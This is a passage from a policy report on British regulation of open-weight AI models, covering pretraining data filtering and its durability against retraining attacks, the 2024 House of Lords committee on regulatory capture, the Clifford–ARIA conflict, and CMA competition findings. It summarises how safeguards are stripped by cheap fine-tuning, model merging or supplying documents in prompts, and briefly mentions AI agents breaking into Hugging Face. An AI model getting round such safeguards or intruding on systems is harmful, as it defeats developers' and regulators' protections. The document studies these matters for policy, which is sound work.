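The researchers then attacked their own models by retraining them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of papers from which the test questions came. The circuit-breaking models soon scored as high as the unfiltered one. The filtered models improved, but they still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered model had before the attack. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to defeat circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. On this evidence, filtering was more than ten times as durable as the best late safeguards.

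EleutherAI's team explained in *Deep Ignorance*, an article for a wider audience, that it was aiming for tamper resistance rather than "tamper-robustness". It did not expect filtering to withstand an attacker with unlimited good data, but hoped it would be enough against people who had little.

### What filtering did not stop

A model can use a fact it never learned if someone includes it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models were close to guessing without the abstract but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they had it. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstract, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the two withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

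In 2025 the researchers thought this weakness mattered less than it seemed, because a person who can find the right paper can read it without a model's help. O'Brien (2026) has since changed position, writing in a forum post in the autumn that the argument suited chatbots, but that agents now give a great deal of help even to people who already know the subject. O'Brien also described filtering as insufficient on its own for open weights and worried that the study had painted a "too rosy" picture.

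Filtering also seems to keep models from learning harmful knowledge but not harmful behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from the training data, their models were not consistently harder to adapt for toxic uses. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because abusive writing requires no precise facts. If they are right, filtering would do little to prevent fraud, since a criminal mostly needs fluent and persuasive writing.

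All four retraining runs together took about 17 hours on two specialist chips. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimated that a single run cost about $50 and concluded that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. The second figure goes slightly beyond the original result, since the filtered models had not caught up when the run ended. This hardly matters, because anyone who can pay for 10,000 steps can pay for more, as O'Brien and colleagues pointed out.

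The researchers instead hoped that a scarcity of data would hinder attackers. The dataset they used for the attack, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and they expected truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. The strength of the safeguard therefore depends roughly on how much the missing documents would help an attacker, and nobody has measured how good those documents need to be.

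### Later experiments

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, studied data filtering in a case where the missing data is easy to get. Protein language models are trained on protein sequences instead of text, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. The team trained models of between 8 million and 3 billion parameters without any viral proteins. As intended, filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and left them about as good at the rest. But the viral sequences are in public databases, and retraining the largest model on them restored its performance for less than $80. The researchers concluded that filtering "does not by itself constitute a robust safeguard" and suggested also controlling access to the models or the data.

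Encouragingly, recovery in their experiments took three to six times as much computing for a model with 3 billion parameters as for one with 650 million. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found a similar trend in language models, where filters became more effective as training used more computing power. It also found that removing individual words and phrases worked better than discarding whole documents.

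Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering and trained models to be bad at the forbidden subject, using medicine as a harmless substitute. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they inserted one that made the model worse at predicting the medical documents they had filtered out. A model with about a billion parameters then needed further training on 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million for a model with filtering alone. This twentyfold advantage fell to threefold in a model a ninth as big. Even so, 2 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the number used to train the model originally.

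These numbers are hard to reconcile with "Deep Ignorance", where filtered models withstood 305 million tokens of further training. Part of the explanation must be that one team measured how well models predicted new text and the other how well they answered exam questions. Their models and filters also differed. *TamperBench* (2026) was built to make such results comparable. It applies the same nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, whereas earlier studies each chose their own attacks and measures. Until a benchmark like this becomes standard, a government that wanted to require "tamper-resistant" models would have no agreed threshold to specify.

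### Open problems that matter for policy

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems. Many concern only researchers, but a few would decide whether a rule on safeguards could work.

A model can lose a few specialised biology topics without becoming much less useful, but attackers and the people who repair programs need the same skill at finding weaknesses. Casper and colleagues count this overlap among the open questions about filtering training data. Moonshot has since tried filtering on a large scale. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company removed hacking data from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filter removed about a sixth of the improvement, and users of the published weights got the rest. O'Brien thought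 the results weak and noted that they came from Moonshot's private tests, while the headlines reported a cut in hacking ability.

Another problem is finding the worst an attacker could do. Besides retraining a model, people can merge it with others, prune it or copy it into a new one, and a safeguard that survives one of these changes may fail under another. Casper and colleagues warn that without standard tests, developers have a reason to build superficial safeguards that pass whatever test is in use. Audits also happen after training, so if the auditor finds that filtering failed, the developer may have to train the whole model again, which few companies would do willingly.

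A rule that required filtering would need a way to check compliance. In principle, a developer could use cryptography to prove that it left certain data out without revealing the rest, but this takes far too much computation for large models. Tracing a model after release is also difficult. Routine modifications can make a watermark in a model's output undetectable, and working out which models on Hugging Face descend from which would take millions of comparisons. Police who found a modified model on a suspect's computer might not be able to tell where it came from.

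Developers have also had little reason to do this work. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight models of 2025. Six mentioned safety-related curation of training data, sometimes in a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported adversarial retraining before release, for its gpt-oss models, and none of the ten described tamper-resistant training or a staged release, though companies may do more than they document. According to the same survey, OpenAI's experiment with filtering training data for gpt-oss failed, but outsiders can't easily tell why because developers rarely disclose how much data they removed.

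### Looking for conditions

AISI's work on tamper resistance looks for conditions under which a developer can publish a powerful model and keep the danger acceptable. The work would make little sense if Britain had decided to ban open release or ignore its risks. Stephen Casper, then at AISI, said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that filtering could help developers "balance safety and innovation in open-source AI". In a written answer on Chinese AI, available on Parallel Parliament, a minister similarly credited open models with innovation, competition and transparency, noted the risk of misuse, and gave AISI the job of developing and testing ways to reduce it. *Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, would go further and make openness depend on demonstrated safety.

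The evidence supports only a modest version of this hope. Filtering probably does stop people with no special data and no skill in retraining models from undoing it themselves, but they can download a model that someone else has retrained. Casper and colleagues mention thousands of uncensored models like the two in AISI's fraud study. Filtering therefore has to stop the most capable person who is willing to share a retrained model, and $100 is not a high barrier for that person.

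A filter is also of little use while an unfiltered open model of similar ability is available, because an attacker will choose that one. Filtering therefore helps only if nearly all the leading open developers do it, and in 2026 the strongest are Chinese companies over which Britain has no authority. Moonshot's decision shows that such a company may filter for its own reasons, but its competitors may not do the same.

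Filtering may work differently on larger models. "Deep Ignorance" used models about four hundred times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the effort needed to undo filtering keeps growing with model size, it might become a real obstacle. But larger models are probably also better at using documents that a user supplies, which is where filtering is weakest. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a while and then fail as models improve, and wants open developers to invest in better methods immediately.

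The full-access audit is a sounder basis for a condition because it does not depend on any safeguard lasting. An auditor can also test the weakness that filtering leaves by giving the retrained model search tools. If the model still adds little to what people can already do, the developer has a good argument for publishing. A sufficiently capable model would add substantially more, and with the methods that exist in 2026 the developer could not fix the problem and would have to withhold the weights.

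## Regulatory capture and the 2024 House of Lords report

If Britain required developers to withhold dangerous models, someone would have to decide which models were dangerous. Many of the people best able to judge work for companies that sell closed models, and those companies would gain if open ones disappeared. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took up this problem in *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024.

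### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the companies they govern instead of the public, for example by keeping new competitors out of the market. The committee described several ways for this to happen. Companies may lobby for such rules, officials who lack technical knowledge may come to depend on a small group of private experts, or everyone involved may think alike, so that nobody challenges a shared mistake. The last two can happen without officials intending it, so the committee wrote of "inadvertent" capture.

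A rule can favour large developers without mentioning their competitors. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British developer of open models, estimated in evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that GPT-4 had cost about $100 million (*Corrected oral evidence*, 12 September 2023). The committee found that developers could already train some open models in six hours for a few hundred dollars. A hypothetical $1 million safety test, required before any release, would add 1% to the cost of a model like GPT-4 but make one of these open models several thousand times as expensive.

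That law might still be good if the cheap models were dangerous enough, so a company's gain from a rule doesn't prove capture. A company that argues for a rule in public, against opponents who also get a hearing, is doing ordinary lobbying. Officials who ask a company how its model works are relying on its expertise, which does little harm if they can check the answer. Officials may also agree with a company for their own reasons. Google's point that nobody can recall an open model is true, even though it suits Google's business.

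All of this can look the same from outside, so it helps to ask whether officials can defend the rule with evidence the company didn't supply, and whether its competitors had a chance to challenge it.

### What open and closed developers told the peers

The committee heard 41 expert witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written evidence. It used the term "open access" for a category of models that includes open-weight ones, because people disagree about what "open source" means.

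Google and Microsoft told the committee that they supported open technology in general but wanted more guardrails on powerful models that anyone could download. Google DeepMind argued that such a release cannot be reversed.

Brooks was more worried about the market. After twenty years, the digital economy had one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud providers, and Brooks thought Britain risked repeating the mistake with AI. Moez Draief, who ran Mozilla.ai, argued before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 8 November 2023 that open models let many people find and fix faults that a few engineers in one place would miss (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

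At the same session, Adriano Koshiyama of Holistic AI, an auditing firm, described open facial recognition software that people were still using even though academics had documented its biases for years and nobody had fixed them. He said a company selling a closed system could at least hire a tester and accept liability. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at York, doubted that a regulator would learn much from access to billions of weights, and would rather know whether the training data suited the job.

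Baroness Harding asked whether the arguments on both sides were simply commercial self-interest. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts open models and so has its own interest, answered that regulators should be somewhat sceptical of anyone from industry.

The committee did not pick a side. Of Britain's roughly 3,170 AI companies, 88% were small or micro businesses, and the peers thought the country would benefit most from a mixture of open and closed technology. The CMA had reached a similar view about the market as a whole. The peers recommended that the government:

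- make market competition an explicit policy objective, without backing open models at the expense of closed ones or the reverse;
- ensure that regulation does not stifle "low-risk open access model providers";
- work with the CMA to keep competition in foundation models under close review.

The words "low-risk" limit the protection. The committee did not ask ministers to shield an open developer whose model was dangerous.

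### How dangerous the peers thought the models were

The committee rated the risks on the scale in the government's National Risk Register. A "moderate" event kills between 41 and 200 people, and a "catastrophic" one kills more than 1,000 or costs tens of billions of pounds. The peers expected that over the following three years language models would mainly make existing crimes easier, with effects between minor and moderate. They worried most about cyberattacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse images and disinformation. After Meta's LLaMA model leaked on to the website 4chan, for instance, users reportedly turned it into hate-speech chatbots within two weeks and evaded attempts to take it down.

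The peers thought catastrophes unlikely within three years but would not rule them out, especially as open models spread. They considered a threat to human survival highly unlikely within a decade. Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told them that there were no agreed warning signs for a catastrophe. The peers called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked AISI to publish a list of warning signs as an immediate priority.

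The three-year forecasts run to early 2027, and some have held up better than others. The peers expected open models to remain behind the best closed ones, and they have, though only by months. The evidence on hacking is more dated. Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group told the committee that language models made attackers more efficient but did not greatly increase their abilities. By July 2026, Kimi K3 had completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks.

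The committee found "a credible security risk" from the uncontrolled spread of highly capable models, but concluded that banning open models entirely "would be disproportionate and likely ineffective". It asked AISI to find ways to track models after release, to standardise their documentation, and to review how far it was safe to publish the code, weights and training data of some types of model. That last request left room for AISI to conclude that developers should keep certain weights private. Viscount Camrose, the minister responsible for AI, took a similar position. He told the peers that if open models could stay at their current level, "we would be very much in favour of it", but that he was worried about the next generation.

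### The argument for caution about closing models

The committee never set out its case against hasty restriction as a single argument, but its chapters support this one:

1. Large companies gain from rules that burden open competitors.
2. The government depends on those companies for expertise.
3. The official debate about risk had become too narrow.
4. The government should therefore have strong evidence before it closes off open models.

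The witnesses gave good evidence that large companies stand to gain from compulsory testing. Draief warned that if testing became very onerous, only the few companies that could afford it would survive. The peers noticed that large technology firms had led many of the calls for compulsory tests. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, warned them against a "government-protected cartel" justified by speculative claims about risk.

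But Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups and has its own reasons to prefer light rules. The large companies also want different things. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic led the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, while Meta and IBM backed the AI Alliance, which promoted open science. Both sides have commercial motives, but these do not show that either side's safety claims are false.

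The evidence of dependence is stronger. Ian Hogarth, who led the government's Frontier AI Taskforce before it became AISI, told the committee that when he arrived, the department had one researcher with a background in machine learning, who had dropped out of a PhD to help the minister. Eleven weeks later the taskforce had ten people with frontier experience, and the private sector was offering such people ten times the pay. Among the ten regulators the committee wrote to, Ofcom, the communications regulator, had about 60 data scientists and machine learning experts, while the Equality and Human Rights Commission had none.

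Hogarth's remedy was to build enough expertise inside the state that companies would no longer be "marking their own homework". Officials who can run their own tests do not have to rely on a developer's claims, but groupthink remains a danger because many of the available experts have worked in the same few laboratories. Paul Christiano, an adviser to the taskforce, had worked at OpenAI. Harding pointed out that the advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society.

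Whether the debate had narrowed depends partly on what one counts. In spring 2023 ministers launched the taskforce to build British capability and encourage the adoption of safe models. By September they had renamed it to emphasise risk at the frontier and disbanded two advisory bodies with broader remits, the AI Council and the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, said the government had gone into "the tunnel of safety and security risks".

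McLean replied that only the public rhetoric had changed and the work remained balanced, and the committee did find programmes on fairness and business adoption that supported this. Hogarth said it was a matter of sequence, with national security first because delay there could do the most harm. Camrose said the government had closed the advisory bodies to become more agile. The government's emphasis had clearly shifted, but there is much less evidence that companies caused the shift. Some of the most worried witnesses had no model to sell. One of them, the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, told the peers that existing security methods were ineffective.

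Even if all three premises hold, they are reasons to check who supplied the evidence for a restriction, and do not settle who should bear the burden of proof when the evidence is uncertain. A government can lift a mistaken restriction, although some small companies may have failed by then, but nobody can reverse the release of a dangerous model. For a model that might help to kill thousands of people, that difference is a reason to ask the developer for strong evidence too. The committee's recommendations fit this view better than a general presumption in favour of openness, since it wanted light treatment for low-risk open models and compulsory tests for the most dangerous models, open or closed.

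### Challenge inside government, and Hogarth's investments

To guard against capture, the committee wanted officials in DSIT and the regulators to face more systematic challenge. Its suggestions included measuring how each new policy or standard affects competition, appointing people to argue against draft policies, training officials in the technology, and publishing proposed technical standards for consultation. Through consultation, developers of open-weight models could object to a standard before it took effect.

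The peers also examined Hogarth's position because he had invested heavily in AI companies before taking the unpaid job. Hogarth told them that the department's most senior official, Sarah Munby, had gone through every investment with him and agreed what to sell, at considerable cost to him. The committee commended this and said there was no suggestion that the investments had influenced government policy, but it complained that the public could not see what had happened. The department had set no deadline for confirming that the sales were complete and had said little about its other steps.

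The committee therefore asked for more information about such arrangements in high-profile AI roles, and for a public statement within six months of an appointment confirming that they were complete.

### Compulsory tests and the power to stop a release

The committee wanted more state power over the most capable models than any minister had proposed. It considered long-term reliance on voluntary agreements "naïve". The recent turmoil at OpenAI had shown that the people who make such promises can change suddenly, and Camrose confirmed that Britain had no testing agreements with Chinese companies. If a developer ignored official advice and published a dangerous model, the peers found few legal means of ordering a recall or making a website take the model down.

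The peers recommended mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact models", with developers sharing the results with the government. Ministers would also take powers to require compliance with safety recommendations, suspend a release, and order a recall or a takedown when there was a credible threat to public safety. AISI would choose which models to test based on a mix of measures such as capability, computing power and cost, after consulting industry, regulators and civil society. The peers said the measures must not create undue barriers, "particularly to open access providers".

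For an open-weight model, these powers are useful almost only for suspending release before publication. A fair test would also be harder for open developers to pass, because it could not give them credit for filters or monitoring. The committee wanted to avoid barriers, but did not say how AISI should reconcile that with a test that is harder for open developers.

The interruption of AISI's access in September 2026 has since supported the peers' doubts about voluntary agreements.

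### The government's reply

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, replied on 17 April 2024. She was cordial and agreed with much of the analysis, but made few new commitments (Donelan, 2024).

| What the committee asked for | What Donelan answered |
|---|---|
| Competition as an explicit policy objective | No such commitment; a bill then before Parliament would strengthen the CMA |
| No stifling of low-risk open providers | Open source has "an important role"; any measures against risky models would be "nuanced, targeted" |
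| Stronger safeguards against capture | No new measures |
| Public information about conflicts of interest | Recruits to AISI's research unit declare conflicts, and officials deal with them under an existing process |
| A shift from narrow safety work towards opportunity | The approach already supports both; the government had invested more than £3.5 billion in AI since 2014 |
| Ethicists and social scientists advising AISI | AISI works with ethicists and will appoint "sociotechnical experts" |
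| A review of which models are safe to publish | No direct answer; risks arise from open and closed models alike |
| A Law Commission review of legal liability | Legal experts are already reviewing it |
| Mandatory tests and power to suspend a release | Some binding measures "will ultimately be required", but not yet |

In her answer on liability, Donelan admitted that early findings suggested businesses using AI could be responsible for risks that arose during a model's development and that they could neither understand nor reduce, while existing law made it hard to hold the developer to account. She promised an update on new duties for developers by the end of 2024, but the Conservatives lost office that July.

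The reply also recorded that the government and the committee both thought it too early for new primary legislation aimed solely at language models. But a power to suspend releases would almost certainly need an Act of Parliament, so agreeing to wait made it easier for ministers to put off the tests the committee had demanded.

Baroness Stowell, the Conservative peer who chaired the committee, replied on 2 May. Stowell (2024) welcomed the assurance to open-source developers but was "disappointed" that the government had not publicly committed to stronger measures against capture, which would need to go beyond declaring interests. She asked again for an explicit competition objective and warned that even an unfounded impression of closeness between policymakers and technology leaders could do lasting damage to public trust.

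Stowell continued to press the government after Labour took power. In a Lords debate that November, she urged ministers planning AI legislation to avoid policies that would limit open-source development or exclude smaller companies, according to Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI*.

By December 2026 no government had made a rule that shut out open developers, so the outcome the committee feared most had not occurred. That is evidence against the crudest form of capture. But companies can also benefit when governments do nothing, and the committee's mandatory tests had not become law either. AISI still needs the goodwill of the companies it tests, which gives the government a reason to avoid offending them. That may be why ministers did not publicly criticise Anthropic over Mythos 5.1, though they may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

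### Matt Clifford, ARIA and Anthropic

Anthropic's appointment of Matt Clifford became public on 2 September 2026. Clifford had advised the Prime Minister on AI and written the government's 2025 action plan for it. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI, and he intended to remain chair while working for Anthropic.

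Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September. The committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), described the Anthropic job as a global lobbying role and called the plan to hold both posts "a clear conflict of interest". Onwurah asked how officials had assessed the conflict and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

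Clifford resigned two days later, saying he did not want the new role to "distract from the vital work that ARIA does". Onwurah said questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

Chris McDonald, the science minister, replied for the government on 18 September that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August with the department's most senior official (McDonald, 2026). Clifford would take no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and neither he nor the company could exploit what he learned at ARIA. These safeguards predated the announcement, although the headline of *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) said they lasted five days. A stricter set then covered a handover period, with Clifford as interim chair until 6 November. During that time, ARIA could not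 form partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight.

In the openDemocracy opinion piece *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, Darling (2026) argued that British start-ups would now compete against the country's best-connected AI lobbyist, who was meant to champion them against American dominance. The advantage Darling describes is one of access, which matters even if no official breaks a rule. Neither Onwurah's questions nor McDonald's answers identified a decision Clifford had made in Anthropic's favour. ARIA also has no say over whether developers may publish weights, so the affair is weak evidence that a closed developer shaped British policy on open models.

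Clifford's case is better evidence for the committee's point about public confidence. In 2024 the peers had asked for early information about how officials manage such conflicts, but McDonald did not set out the arrangements for MPs until twelve days after Clifford had decided to go. The peers were thinking mainly of people who, like Hogarth, bring private investments into government. Hogarth could sell shares, but Clifford could not give up his interest without giving up one of his jobs. He could leave the room when ARIA discussed Anthropic, but recusal would not remove what he already knew about the government's plans.

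Onwurah had asked whether any conflict of interest would be too serious to manage through recusal. McDonald's letter did not name one, but said officials would consider how to strengthen the new department's procedures.

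## Open models as a source of competition

The CMA, the competition regulator, opened a review of foundation models on 4 May 2023, nine months before the Lords committee reported. Its launch document, *AI Foundation Models Initial review*, said that digital markets with strong early competition had sometimes come to be dominated by a few firms, and that the CMA wanted principles in place before the same could happen in AI. After hearing from more than 70 developers, business users, academics and others, the CMA published its main findings that September in *AI Foundation Models* (2023).

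### What published weights make cheaper

The CMA distinguished between firms that build foundation models and firms that put those models into products. A builder needs computing power, data, skilled staff, money and a route to customers, such as its own website, a cloud company's platform, or a place inside a search engine or office software.

Published weights help a firm most when it wants to adapt a model instead of building one. According to estimates the CMA collected, the computing for Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model cost about $4 million, and that for a much larger model from Microsoft and Nvidia cost about $100 million. Researchers adapted LLaMA models into the chatbots Vicuna for about $300, Alpaca for about $600 and Koala for about $100. Vicuna's developers claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality, though the CMA noted that the industry had no agreed test for such claims.

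The table sets the CMA's findings beside the difference that published weights make.

| What a firm needs | What the CMA found in 2023 | What published weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power to train a model | Often available only through a partnership with a large cloud company | A firm that adapts a model avoids this cost; a firm that builds one still pays it |
| Computing power to run a model | A cost for every request, which grows with use | The firm can choose its host or use its own machines, but still pays |
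| Data | Mostly public web text, with private data becoming more important | The firm gets what the model learned, without the data itself |
| Expertise | Scarce; 65% of new AI PhDs joined industry in 2021, against 41% in 2011 | Adapting a model takes fewer specialists |
| Funding | Some newcomers could raise it; Mistral, a French developer, got $113 million when it was four weeks old | Products need less money, but a free rival makes it harder to charge for a new model |
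| Routes to customers | Large firms already own popular search engines, office software and devices | Very little |

Even cheap adaptation depended on the leading companies. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, and OpenAI's terms prohibited using ChatGPT's answers to develop competing models. Adaptation also requires a continuing supply of strong open models. One prominent contributor to open models told the CMA that it intended to stop developing them.

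Developers that trained their own models told the CMA that they waited six to nine months for reserved cloud capacity. Downloading LLaMA did not shorten the wait. Some developers described a partnership with a cloud company as "critically important". The main potential partners were Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all had their own models or a stake in another developer's.

### How a free model limits prices

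An open-weight model can hold down the price of a closed one without being as good. The CMA's examples were sorting customer reviews and writing product descriptions, which smaller models could do well enough. A simple way to express the limit is:

highest price of the closed model = c + v + s

A closed developer can charge up to c + v + s before the customer leaves, where c is what the customer would pay to run the open model, v is the extra value the customer gets from the closed one, and s is the cost of switching. Suppose a job costs £2 on a hosted open model, the closed model's better work is worth £5 more, and switching costs £1 per job. The closed developer can then charge up to £8. If a new open model cuts the difference in value to £1, the limit falls to £4.

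The effect is strong for routine tasks, where v is close to zero, and weak for work that only the best models can do. In 2023 the CMA did not know which kind of work would dominate. It expected a few large firms to control the market if most customers came to need the strongest models. Smaller developers and open models would have more room to compete if models with a range of abilities met customers' needs.

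Large companies can affect the other two terms. A cloud company sets much of c, since most customers rent the machines they use. A company that builds its own AI model into its office software raises s, because a customer who prefers another model has to leave a product that staff already use.

### Six principles and three risks

In September 2023 the CMA proposed seven principles for the market: access to inputs, diversity, choice, flexibility to switch, fair dealing, transparency and accountability. It included open models under diversity, arguing that they can help "reduce barriers to entry and expansion" (quoted in Clifford Chance's *AI Foundation Models*, 2024).

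The CMA confirmed the principles in April 2024 and set out the evidence in its *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024). The regulator merged flexibility into choice because both were about letting customers decide how to use models and change their minds. It also widened diversity to cover types of model as well as business models, and kept the mention of both open and closed models. The principles have no legal force, so a company that ignores one breaks the law only if its conduct also breaches competition or consumer law.

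That spring, the CMA used a Stanford University catalogue to count 52 open models and 21 closed or limited ones among those released since September. About 71% of these were open, but the catalogue listed more than 120 releases in the period, so dozens were in neither group. The count also gives a tiny research model the same weight as GPT-4 and does not measure how many people use each model.

Better evidence of competition came from what people built with open models. Abacus.AI had adapted an open Alibaba model and claimed that its version beat both the original and GPT-3.5. Business users told the CMA that they might start with a closed model because it was ready to use, then move to an open one to cut costs or to avoid depending on a supplier that could retire the model.

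The CMA was more worried about the market as a whole. In its shorter update, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), it described three connected risks:

- firms that control computing power, data or expertise might withhold them from competitors;
- firms with popular products might use them to steer customers towards their own models;
- partnerships between large firms and model developers might strengthen the power that the large firms already had.

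The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found more than 90 partnerships and investments since 2019 involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. Most did not appear to give the large firm a stake of 50% or more. The CMA accepted that independent developers might need such deals to survive, but suspected that some companies had structured theirs to escape merger control. Linklaters' *Oops AI did it again* describes a sharper tone from the CMA than in 2023, when it spoke of guiding the market without forcing it.

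The CMA also warned that burdensome safety rules might leave only large firms able to comply, and it backed the Lords committee's call for an explicit competition objective. But it thought both open and closed models needed effective safeguards. In 2023 it had acknowledged that the open models that promote competition might also help criminals run more convincing scams, and that regulation might have to balance the benefit against the risk.

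### Open first, closed later

A company can also use openness as a temporary strategy. It publishes a model, and other firms build products and train staff around it. Once the company has enough users, it keeps the next version private or tightens the licence. Those users then have to pay, fall behind or rebuild their products on another model. The CMA took this concern from its American counterpart, the Federal Trade Commission, which had warned in June 2023 about "open first, closed later" tactics.

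The CMA already had a possible example in Mistral, which published its first models in 2023 and then released its newest ones in 2024 under paid commercial licences. Stability AI had also begun to charge some commercial users for rights to its models.

When the developer of an open model keeps its next version private, customers suffer less immediate harm than when a company suspends a closed model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Customers can keep using the weights they downloaded, because the developer cannot recall them and common licences such as Apache 2.0 grant permanent rights.

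The protection wears off as newer models appear. If an open developer stops publishing and nobody replaces it, the gap between open and closed models grows by one day every day. In the formula above, v then rises month by month, and so does the price a closed developer can charge.

Licences can restrict how people use a model even when its weights are available. Meta allowed only research use of the original LLaMA. It opened Llama 2 to businesses in July 2023, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for permission, and nobody could use the model's outputs to improve a competing language model. The first condition affected only a few very large companies, while the second also affected small developers that hoped to use Llama 2 to build a better model.

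### What open developers did in 2025 and 2026

The record since the CMA's review is mixed.

| Developer | What it did | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Published two Llama 4 models in April 2025; kept the weights of Muse Spark private in April 2026 | Towards closed |
| Alibaba | Published most of its Qwen3 models from April 2025; kept the strongest, Qwen3-Max, private that September | Open below the top |
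| Mistral | Kept Medium 3 private in May 2025; published Large 3 under Apache 2.0 that December | Closed, then open |
| DeepSeek | Replaced its own licence with the permissive MIT licence in 2025 | Looser licence |
| OpenAI | Published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since 2019 | Open below the top |
| Google | Published Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in April 2026, in place of its own stricter terms; kept Gemini private | Open below the top, looser licence |
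| Moonshot | Published the weights of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro in 2026 | Still open |

Meta fits the CMA's concern best. Much of the open work that the CMA described was built on Meta's Llama models, and Meta then withheld its new flagship, Muse Spark. But the change of policy does not prove that Meta had released open models only to draw developers in. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, citing safety. The poor reception of Llama 4 and the rising cost of training were other possible reasons. Meta also said it hoped to open later versions of Muse Spark. A British start-up that had built on Llama faced the same problem whatever Meta's motive.

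By then, that start-up could download strong models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and others, often on easier terms than Meta's. Adapting a new model costs money, but far less than training one. So the strategy does the most harm when a single company supplies nearly all the good open models, as Meta came close to doing in 2023. Mistral's return to open release also suggests that competition between open developers can push a company to reopen its models, since a company that charges for a middling model will struggle against free ones.

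Alibaba, OpenAI and Google publish good models but keep their best ones closed. This is the most common pattern in the table, and the CMA's account of the strategy does not quite cover it. It can limit competition without misleading anyone. Customers with routine work can choose freely, but those who need the strongest models often have only closed ones to choose from.

### Five merger inquiries

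In April 2024 the CMA promised to step up its use of merger control. To investigate a partnership, it must show that one firm gained at least "material influence" over the other, meaning a real ability to shape its policy. The deal must also pass a test of size or market share, and the main tests at the time were British turnover above £70 million for the target or a combined share of at least 25% of a market.

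It looked at five partnerships.

| Partnership | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024: no power to investigate | Microsoft had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection AI | September 2024: cleared | Hiring Inflection's team counted as a merger, but Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024: no power to investigate | The deal met neither the turnover test nor the market share test |
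| Alphabet (Google's parent) and Anthropic | November 2024: no power to investigate | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025: no power to investigate | Microsoft's influence dated from 2019 and had not grown into control |

The CMA blocked none of these deals, and in four cases it never assessed whether the partnership harmed competition. Those four decisions are therefore weak evidence that the deals were harmless, and better evidence for the CMA's own suspicion that ordinary merger rules miss many such arrangements. The Inflection decision extended the rules a little, though, because Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff without buying the company.

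Only the Mistral inquiry concerned a developer known mainly for open models. The CMA did not have to decide whether Microsoft's investment might lead Mistral to stop releasing its models openly.

### New powers and a steer towards growth

The CMA had expected to rely on new powers as well. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 became law in May 2024, and its digital markets rules took effect on 1 January 2025. They let the CMA give a very large firm "strategic market status" in an activity if the firm has substantial and entrenched market power in it. The CMA can then set rules for the firm's conduct and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them.

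In October 2025 the CMA designated Google for general search, and Apple and Google for their mobile platforms. The search designation covered AI-generated answers in Google's results but not its Gemini assistant. These designations address the second risk the CMA identified in 2024, that firms will steer customers through products they already control. An independent developer with a good assistant built on an open-weight model might benefit if it can reach iPhone users on fairer terms.

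A separate investigation of cloud services, which ended in July 2025, covered computing power. The inquiry group found that Amazon and Microsoft each accounted for 30% to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure. It recommended that the CMA consider designating both companies under the new Act. Designation would be the most direct way to help a British host of open models that rents its machines from one of them.

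Ministers were meanwhile pressing the CMA to support economic growth. In January 2025 they replaced its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's British business. That May they issued a "strategic steer", a non-binding statement of priorities. In it they asked the CMA to put growth and investment at the centre of its work, to be quicker and more predictable, and to avoid duplicating foreign regulators' action where it already solved a problem in Britain.

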